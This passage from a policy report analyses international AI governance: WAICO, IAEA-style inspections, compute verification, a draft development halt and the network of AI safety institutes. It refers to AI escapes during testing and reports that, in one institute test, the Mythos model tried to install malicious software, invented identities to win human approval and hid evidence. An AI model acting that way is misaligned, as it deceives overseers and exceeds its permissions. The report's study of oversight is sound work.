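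WAICO therefore fits coordination best. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, argues that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and bringing governments together, and that WAICO can do this without replacing existing forums. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* likewise argues that it can shape how people use AI without formal authority. This is plausible for shared formats, but no G7 or EU country had joined when the article appeared, so WAICO might equally establish one of two rival standards. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The article adds that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains.

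WAICO's other strength is capacity-building, which weakest-link components require. China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all of them went to the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That could equip a small regulator if the trainees learned to test and secure AI systems, not only to use them. Members seem more interested in using AI. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates asked for a department on AI ethics and for affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

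Open-source development could reduce safety if members publish the weights of dangerous models. The agreement also promotes safe and trustworthy AI, so its effect on safety depends largely on whether members exempt such models from the open-source effort.

WAICO members will pay dues according to their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. Magliveras finds this choice hard to explain. It spares members a negotiation over dues, but a country's class is unrelated to the risks its AI companies create. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if its Council approves and the gift does not distort its aims. A member can leave on one year's notice, so WAICO could not force an unwilling state to keep following a burdensome rule.

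### What nuclear inspectors count

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The IAEA does several jobs, but the comparison usually refers to its inspections, which check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

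The inspectors work like auditors. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and they weigh samples, check seals and review camera footage. For each site they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg, it should end the year with 510 kg. If inspectors measure 503 kg, 7 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats roughly 8 kg as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone has made a bomb, so even a small measurement error matters.

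The same calculation does not work for model weights. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the closing stock is unchanged and accounting would not detect the theft.

Chips are a better match, since they are physical objects that are made, sold and eventually scrapped. But inspectors couldn't tell from a chip count what the chips had done, so they would also need to account for computing time. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Running all year, they would provide 876 million chip-hours. If the company can account for only 800 million, the missing 76 million would be enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a very large training run. Some of the missing time would be harmless, because chips break down and stand idle, and inspectors would have to distinguish it from hidden use.

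The amount of computation needed for a dangerous ability also changes over time, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and stays nearly the same. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from before 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ in four years, and any fixed limit on computation would soon fail to cover it.

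The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is which states most need inspecting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open some civilian sites. The system mainly keeps other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In AI, the leading states most need checking, above all the United States and China. An inspectorate that exempted them would be suited to limiting the spread of dangerous abilities to new countries, but it would not slow the race among the leaders. The inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other under their arms treaties are a closer precedent for inspecting the leaders.

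The IAEA also has little power of its own. If its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because much of the work was done at undeclared sites. Members responded with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

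Two other features of the IAEA are worth copying. It helps states with civilian nuclear technology, which gives them a reason to accept inspectors. It also sends experts to review the safety and security of nuclear sites when a state asks, much like the help needed to secure model weights. However, an AI agency founded now might wait many years for real authority. The IAEA began work in 1957, but the treaty that gave its inspectors most of their work took effect in 1970.

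### Verifying how states use computing power

Researchers have suggested ways to check what chips do without revealing a company's secrets. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would later compare the snapshots from a sample of chips with the company's account of its training runs.

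Sampling needs surprisingly few chips. If a company uses a share f of its chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a company's chips are on a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 chips have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, whether the company has ten thousand chips or a million. If only 0.1 per cent are, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. The method does not cover chips that the company never declared, so it also requires a record of who bought every advanced chip.

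*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches to verifying compliance. Three rely on security features in the chips or on separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A state that defeats one approach may still fail to defeat the rest. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or test many of the tools. Verification by people could begin earlier, although it depends on how safely employees can report violations, which varies greatly between countries.

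### An agreement to halt development

The most restrictive proposals would stop advanced AI development until researchers can make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, is a detailed draft of such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored runs above 10²². Members would move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into facilities that other members could monitor.

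Sixteen chips at the speed assumed above would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group of chips below the size threshold could hardly break the ban by itself. It could, however, complete a run of 10²² operations in about two weeks. The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Without this research ban, better methods would let developers do more and more with the permitted computing.

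On the checklist, the draft supports mutual restraint and names the right leading contributors. It also addresses the need for information through chip tracking, one of the few practical ways to find hidden development. But the accounting would have to be very precise. In the example of the company with 100,000 chips, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use less than 0.1 per cent of a year's computing time.

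Participation is the main obstacle, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. A leader would give up more under a halt than under pacing, because a halt stops progress even where safety research would have kept up. A halt is therefore most likely to appeal to governments that already think the danger is great and expect others to agree.

### One body or several

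A single agency could perform all these functions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, suggest that it would carry more political weight, avoid duplicated work and spare poorer states the expense of attending many forums. But a large body adapts slowly, and if it is poorly designed, the whole system suffers. They warn that locking in a bad central body could be worse than having many small ones.

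A single body also makes it easier for states to trade across issues. Suppose state P loses 2 from a rule on safeguards and gains 3 from a technology-sharing scheme, while state Q gains 4 from the rule and loses 1 from the scheme. If separate bodies handled the two, P would block the rule and Q would block the scheme, but in one body they could accept both, for a net gain of 1 to P and 3 to Q. Linking the issues can also do harm, because a dispute over one can hold up the other.

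The Carnegie Endowment instead expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, scientific bodies, funds and city networks side by side. Carnegie argues that this would suit AI because work has to advance on several fronts at once, membership can vary with the issue, and governments can begin with non-binding agreements while treaties remain out of reach.

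It also describes how the institutions can leave gaps and repeat one another's work when no one directs them. Dissatisfied states can also choose the forum that suits them or found a rival, which Carnegie considers especially likely between the United States and China. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement between major powers can fragment a system.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on the type of component. Overlap between research bodies may be an advantage, since independent attempts raise the chance of success. For summation components, overlap wastes some effort, but a shared list of who is testing what can prevent most of the waste. For coordination goods, rival standards split the users. For weakest-link components and restraint, a choice of bodies can ruin the result, because a state that dislikes the strict body can join the lax one and still claim to be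 cooperating. Governments could therefore leave research to many institutions while agreeing on one binding minimum for safeguards and the security of model weights.

### Members and votes

One organisation could serve several types if its membership and voting rules varied by type. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists the main structural options and treats membership, scope, the distribution of votes and the majority required as separate choices.

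Suppose five states want a safety standard set at levels 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively, and each will vote for any rise up to its own level. Under unanimity the standard will be 2. If four of the five have to agree it will be 4, and under a simple majority it will be 5. Under unanimity, the least willing state sets the level, just as it does under the weakest-link rule. But majority voting can't solve the problem by itself, because the state that wanted 2 can ignore the vote or leave.

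WAICO's voting rule could let it take decisions without the members who matter most. Two-thirds of the members form a quorum, and if the Council can't reach consensus, it decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members the quorum is 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision, which is less than half the membership. This may be acceptable for a shared reporting format, since nobody has to use a bad one. But a rule on restraint would mean little if the 18 did not include the states able to build advanced systems. The agreement also needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras notes that two of three members would then be a quorum, and one could decide alone if the other abstained.

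Different tasks suit different decision rules. When members of the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, cannot agree, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of members and of members who contribute 60 per cent of the money. That suits a testing fund, because neither payers nor recipients can outvote the other. A research centre could leave the choice of projects to experts, while an agreement on restraint would need the consent of every state it restrains. WAICO's Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could in principle give each its own rule. Giving all these bodies the same members would still make secrets harder to protect, because states that help to write a reporting format do not need to see how a rival guards its models.

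### Matches and gaps

The table shows the closest match for each component among the proposals and new bodies. No agency is designed for containment during testing, even though the escapes of 2026 happened at that stage. No body plans to collect reports of ordinary failures from companies in every region. Once a model's weights are public, the proposals offer only some help with repairs.

| Component | Closest match | What fits | Main mismatch |
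|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | AI Safety Project or a research consortium | Pools money and computing power | Access to leading models is uncertain |
| Evaluation science | National AI safety institutes | They can divide the testing | No agency here has a duty to fund the common work |
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel | Experts, not governments, write it | Relies on published evidence |
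| Security of model weights | Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Standards, with help to meet them | No agreed way to inspect leading developers |
| Safeguards against misuse | Certification of jurisdictions | Lax states lose foreign customers | Weak hold on states with large home markets |
| Containment during testing | None | A standards body could add it | Nobody watches the tests, including those of contractors |
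| Incident reporting: lessons | None | WAICO members plan to share good practice | No duty on companies to report |
| Incident reporting: alarms | US–China incident channel | Links the two leading states | Leaves out other states, with no agreed threshold |
| Restraint in development | Agreement to halt development, with chip inspections | Names the right states and tracks their chips | The leaders have not agreed to it |
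| Common standards | WAICO and the UN Global Dialogue | Open to every state | Risk of rival standards |
| Protection after weights become public | Frontier AI Collaborative, in part | Could repair flaws in critical systems | Does not reach most software owners |

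## How well the network of AI safety institutes fits

Most of the international agencies proposed since 2023 have not been created, but national AI safety institutes have been testing models together since 2024 without a treaty, inspectors or penalties. Their record is evidence of how much AI safety governments can supply through technical cooperation alone.

### Ten members

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that concentrate on the safety of advanced AI, put evaluations at the centre of their work and have no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, which opened at about the same time, also evaluates models, but it regulates the EU's whole AI market as well.

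The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026, so China and India were still outside the network.

Members met in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December. After San Diego they dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first joint guide to good practice.

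### New names and new mandates

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, according to *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*, an article on the Spanish-language news site Cronicaweb. This probably did little to reduce its supply of global public goods, since a biased system mostly harms people in the country that uses it.

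The American changes went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It also reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements with developers allowed testing in classified environments.

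Other countries see little of this work. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked it to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It still publishes on methods. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

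### Uneven budgets

Few members publish budgets that are easy to compare, and most of the available figures date from 2024.

| Member | Published funding |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About $80–90 million a year (2026) |
| United States | $10–15 million a year (2026) |
| Canada | C$50 million (announced in 2024) |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up the AI Office |
| Singapore | $37 million to set up its centre in 2022 |
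| Japan and France | Unclear in 2024 |

The budget ranges for Britain and the United States reflect two accounts. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, gives $15 million for the American institute and almost $90 million for the British one. Staffing was also uneven in 2024, when Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people at the American institute and dozens of researchers at the British one.

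Spending also has little to do with where companies build AI. Delo cites Stanford University's AI Index, which lists 59 notable models released by American developers in the previous year and one by British developers. The American centre therefore has $170,000 to $250,000 a year for each of those 59 models. If states paid for testing in proportion to their responsibility for the risk, the American budget would be far larger than the British one.

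### The joint testing exercises

Members have run three joint exercises, and two members have run a follow-up. The first exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot led by American, British and Singaporean experts. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given. Because the weights were public, no institute needed a developer's permission to take part.

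The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They gave two models with published weights more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so part of the apparent difference between languages could have come from the grading.

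The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. The same nine members took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models, focusing on methodological problems rather than ranking the models.

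One of those problems was that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, often because they failed to identify who should see it. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested this further in a joint evaluation in June 2026. They noted that automated and human graders may score the same behaviour differently because they interpret the task and its context differently. People in two countries may likewise disagree about whether an assistant should forward a colleague's medical note to a manager, and engineering will not settle that disagreement.

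The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not on the lists of participants for the second and third.

### When two results can be compared

The exercises suggest that two institutes can compare results only if they grade the same way. Suppose two agents each leak private data in 30 per cent of tasks. One institute tests the first agent with a grader that catches 90 per cent of leaks, and another tests the second with a grader that catches 60 per cent. If neither grader raises false alarms, the institutes will report leak rates of about 27 and 18 per cent.

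| | Leaks reported for the first agent | Leaks reported for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each institute uses its own grader | 27% | 18% |
| Both use the better grader | 27% | 27% |
| Both use the worse grader | 18% | 18% |

When a different grader scores each agent, the second agent seems a third safer than the first, although they are equally careless. When the same grader scores both, even the less accurate one, the institutes can at least see that the agents are alike. A shared grader does not help if its accuracy varies with the language, so the multilingual exercise also needed human reviewers.

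*Best Practice* (2026), the guide that members of NAAIMES (the network's new initials) completed in July, reaches the same conclusion. It recommends that evaluators always grade outputs with the same criteria and the same graders, and that they check a sample of automated grades against human ones. It is less strict about prompts, because a prompt that works badly with a given model reveals little about what that model can do. Two institutes that want to measure the most each model can do may therefore need to prompt the models differently.

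The guide covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

### Shared testing

Running tests is a summation component. The joint exercises added less to the total than one might expect, because members ran the same kinds of task to compare methods. The multilingual exercise was a partial exception, since each language that one team could translate and judge was a language the others did not have to cover.

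Most testing happens in national programmes, and it adds to the common total only if other institutes learn about it. The 40 or more American evaluations help the US government and the developers whose models were tested. If the results stay secret, other institutes may repeat the tests unless they at least know which models the American centre has tested and for what.

Canada's institute has worked on the harder question of what to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, issued by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), sets out principles for reporting. According to the network's summary, evaluators should be as open as they can about aims and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons. The call that President Macron launched in Paris on 9 November 2026 may lead to a public directory of non-sensitive evaluation results.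 *International security of the AI* (2026), from the small Lebanese outlet Libnanews, reports that seven companies signed the text, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and that it has no timetable or sanctions.

No member of the network is obliged to do any testing for the others, so the total amount of testing depends heavily on Britain, which has the largest budget but hardly any leading AI developers of its own.

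### Common methods

The network does best at agreeing on methods, which is a coordination good. After San Diego, members published eight points of consensus in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it, report how uncertain the result is, and consider different languages and cultures. These practices take little effort, and nobody gains by refusing them.

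The institutes did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. This gap is significant because the template is the part of the work that most depends on everyone doing the same thing. A loose template suits every kind of test but makes results harder to compare.

The methods in the July 2026 guide may spread through European law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the guide notes. If European regulators accept the network's methods as meeting that requirement, companies that sell in the EU will have a reason to use them, wherever they are based. Chinese institutions are not part of the network, so they could develop different methods, perhaps through China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

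### Training and containment

Training new institutes serves weakest-link components if it reaches the contributors whose failures endanger everyone. The network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, many of which have little money. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that France's institute added on setting priorities. The institute advises evaluators to decide what decision a test will inform, begin with a light version, and go deeper only if the first results justify it. This advice helps small institutes, but it does more to increase the number of tests than to protect people from the least careful tester.

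Institutes test models themselves. According to NIST's May announcement, developers often give the American centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Weight security and containment then depend partly on the institute holding the model. Each institute that joins the work adds tests, but it also adds a place where something could escape. The guide has no advice of its own on isolating test machines and refers readers to other documents.

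Scientists have asked for an institution to fill this gap. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories and responded to the year's escapes, recommended that organisations disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet by default. It also called for an international body to standardise safe practice where testers need a connection, and to record every failure of containment. The institutes have the expertise to write such a standard, and members plan to cover agents in their next guides. But a complete record of failures would depend on companies reporting their own mistakes, which the network cannot make them do.

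### The strongest institute's research

Developing methods and tools is best-shot or better-shot work, and UK AISI is the leading candidate to do it. Its free evaluation software, Inspect, includes many public tests, so a new institute can start without building its own. UK AISI also publishes measurements that other governments can use directly. According to UK AISI, the newest models with published weights matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One careful estimate like this is more useful to Kenya or Australia than several rough ones.

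This can continue only if the leading institute has access to the newest models and shares what it learns. Britain has mostly shared what it learns, but it has no control over its access to the models.

### Access by permission

Developers voluntarily let institutes test unreleased models. The first such agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the American institute, in August 2024, were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The British institute cannot approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

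Governments can also block another country's institute from testing their companies' models. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

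Both governments belong to the network, but their membership made no visible difference. Membership gave Britain no right to the models, and Britain recovered its access through ministers. The episode also shows that the strongest contributor to a best-shot component can depend on a state that spends an eighth as much.

An institute that can lose its access to models has a reason to soften its findings. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that closeness to industry might affect impartiality. The British institute has offered some reassurance by publishing unflattering results about Anthropic's Mythos model. In one test the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then tried to hide the evidence, all without being told to. But one institute's candour in one year does not remove the incentive. Only a law that obliges developers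 to submit models would do that. Among the network's members, the EU, whose AI Office is a regulator, comes closest to having one.

An invitation alone might not end China's absence from the network, because China would first have to decide who should attend. Delo reports that China has no specialised central body for AI safety. Several agencies share oversight of AI companies, and many of the best technical experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

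### The case for asking little

Defenders of a technical network can argue that it works because it requires little of its members. Governments that want strict rules and governments that want none both benefit from measuring AI well, so they can work on it together while disagreeing on other matters. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made roughly this argument after the Paris meeting, when she called for more exchanges on risk assessment and added that states could pursue different approaches to overseeing models.

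The network's survival supports the argument. It has kept all ten members through a change of American president and the renaming of its two best-known institutes. The Trump administration has refused to sign international texts on AI safety, yet its centre hosted the San Diego meeting. The American motive for staying is clear from a February 2026 statement, in which NIST (2026) promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and observed that the emerging consensus reflected much of the centre's own work. With coordination goods, states often take part to shape the standard that everyone will use.

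But because membership requires little, a member can stop contributing without losing anything. The network's guides are public, so a government that withdrew from joint testing could still use them. The United States has come close to doing this, since it contributes to methods but keeps its results to itself. The network may also drift from its original purpose. The guide refers often to trust and adoption, and one of its examples concerns whether a company's hiring tool should prioritize not missing good candidates or not admitting weak ones. That is reasonable to measure, but a mistake by the company would not endanger other countries.

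Nobody designed the network to restrain developers, so it would be unfair to blame it for failing to do so. There is also little sign that it has displaced anything stronger, because the governments that prefer technical talks were unlikely to sign a treaty. Its methods could help prepare for one, since rivals who agree to limit dangerous AI abilities will need tests that both sides trust, and the institutes are among the few public bodies with practice in building such tests.

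### What middle-sized states can supply

A middle-sized state that spent its budget copying Britain's research would usually add nothing, since only the best result counts. It can contribute more through work where size matters less.

Singapore is the clearest example. It helped to lead all three joint exercises, and Singapore AISI's paper for the network, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), took up one of the questions left open in San Diego. Most evaluation research concerns models, but people use applications built on them, and a safe model can be part of a badly designed product. Singapore also brought scientists together to agree on priorities for safety research and is planning a second edition. In a February 2026 discussion in New Delhi, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), its minister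 for digital development, Josephine Teo, compared the task to setting safe distances behind the A380, a very large airliner whose wake can destabilize the aircraft following it. Authorities had to do lengthy testing before they could turn the science into a rule.

Countries can also contribute by testing models in their own languages. Kenya can judge whether a model's answer in Kiswahili is dangerous more cheaply and reliably than Britain can, and this gives everyone new coverage. A state can also train its neighbours. Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to set up a regional AI safety network, and its minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in New Delhi that rules without the ability to enforce them are only strong on paper. Regional bodies could bring in countries that have no institute of their own.

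Small groups can act without waiting for the rest, as Singapore and South Korea did with their study of data leaks. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat who chaired the New Delhi discussion, argued that such countries also have market leverage and could pool their resources.

### Dividing one year's work

Suppose ten hypothetical institutes have budgets of $2 million to $80 million, totaling $160 million. They agree to divide a year's work by type of component, starting with the components that must be in place before the others are safe or useful.

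Common methods come first because they are cheap. Adopting the shared grading rules and report format costs each institute $0.2 million, whatever its size.

A secure facility for containing models tested without safeguards costs $4 million a year, and ordinary precautions for less dangerous tests cost $0.5 million. If all ten institutes built secure facilities, they would spend $40 million a year, and the two smallest could not afford one. If each facility had a 1 per cent chance of an escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape would be about 10 per cent. Three facilities would cost $12 million and reduce that chance to about 3 per cent, while still letting institutes check one another's results, so A, B and C run them. A also pays for the ordinary precautions of the three smallest institutes, which cost $1.5 million, less than 2 per cent of its budget. A benefits because an agent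 that escaped from H could attack computers in A.

Research should be concentrated in a few large programmes. Suppose a full programme to develop new tests costs $20 million and has a 30 per cent chance of a breakthrough, while a small effort has a 1 per cent chance. If every institute spent a quarter of its budget on its own project, A would have a full programme, the other nine would each have a small effort, and the chance of at least one breakthrough would be 36 per cent. These projects would cost $40 million in total, which could instead pay for two full programmes and raise that chance to 51 per cent. A would fund one, B, C, D and E would share the other, and all the remaining money would go to testing.

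| Institute | Budget ($m) | Common methods | Containment | Research | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 20 | 54.3 |
| B | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 7.8 |
| C | 15 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| D | 12 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.3 |
| E | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.3 |
| F | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.3 |
| G | 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.3 |
| H | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| I | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| J | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
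| Total | 160 | 2 | 15.5 | 40 | 102.5 |

At $0.1 million a test, the ten institutes can run 1,025 tests. If they chose at random from 1,025 worthwhile tests, without a shared list, they would cover only about 730 of them. A, B and C have the secure facilities, so they should test the unreleased models. D to G can test agents built on public models, and H, I and J can test in languages that the others cannot judge. J's 18 tests are a small share of the total but may be the only ones in its language.

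The smaller institutes do not send money to A, and only four of them fund outside research. D and E may still be tempted to leave the second programme to B and C, so each of the four should make its pledge conditional on the others'.

The plan is vulnerable to losing access to unreleased models. Suppose E's country is home to the leading developers, and half of A's 543 tests need models that those developers have not yet released. If E's government blocked access, A would lose about 270 tests, more than four times as many as E runs itself. A could spend the money on testing released models instead, but the public would already be using them. E mainly contributes permission to test unreleased models, which does not appear in its budget.
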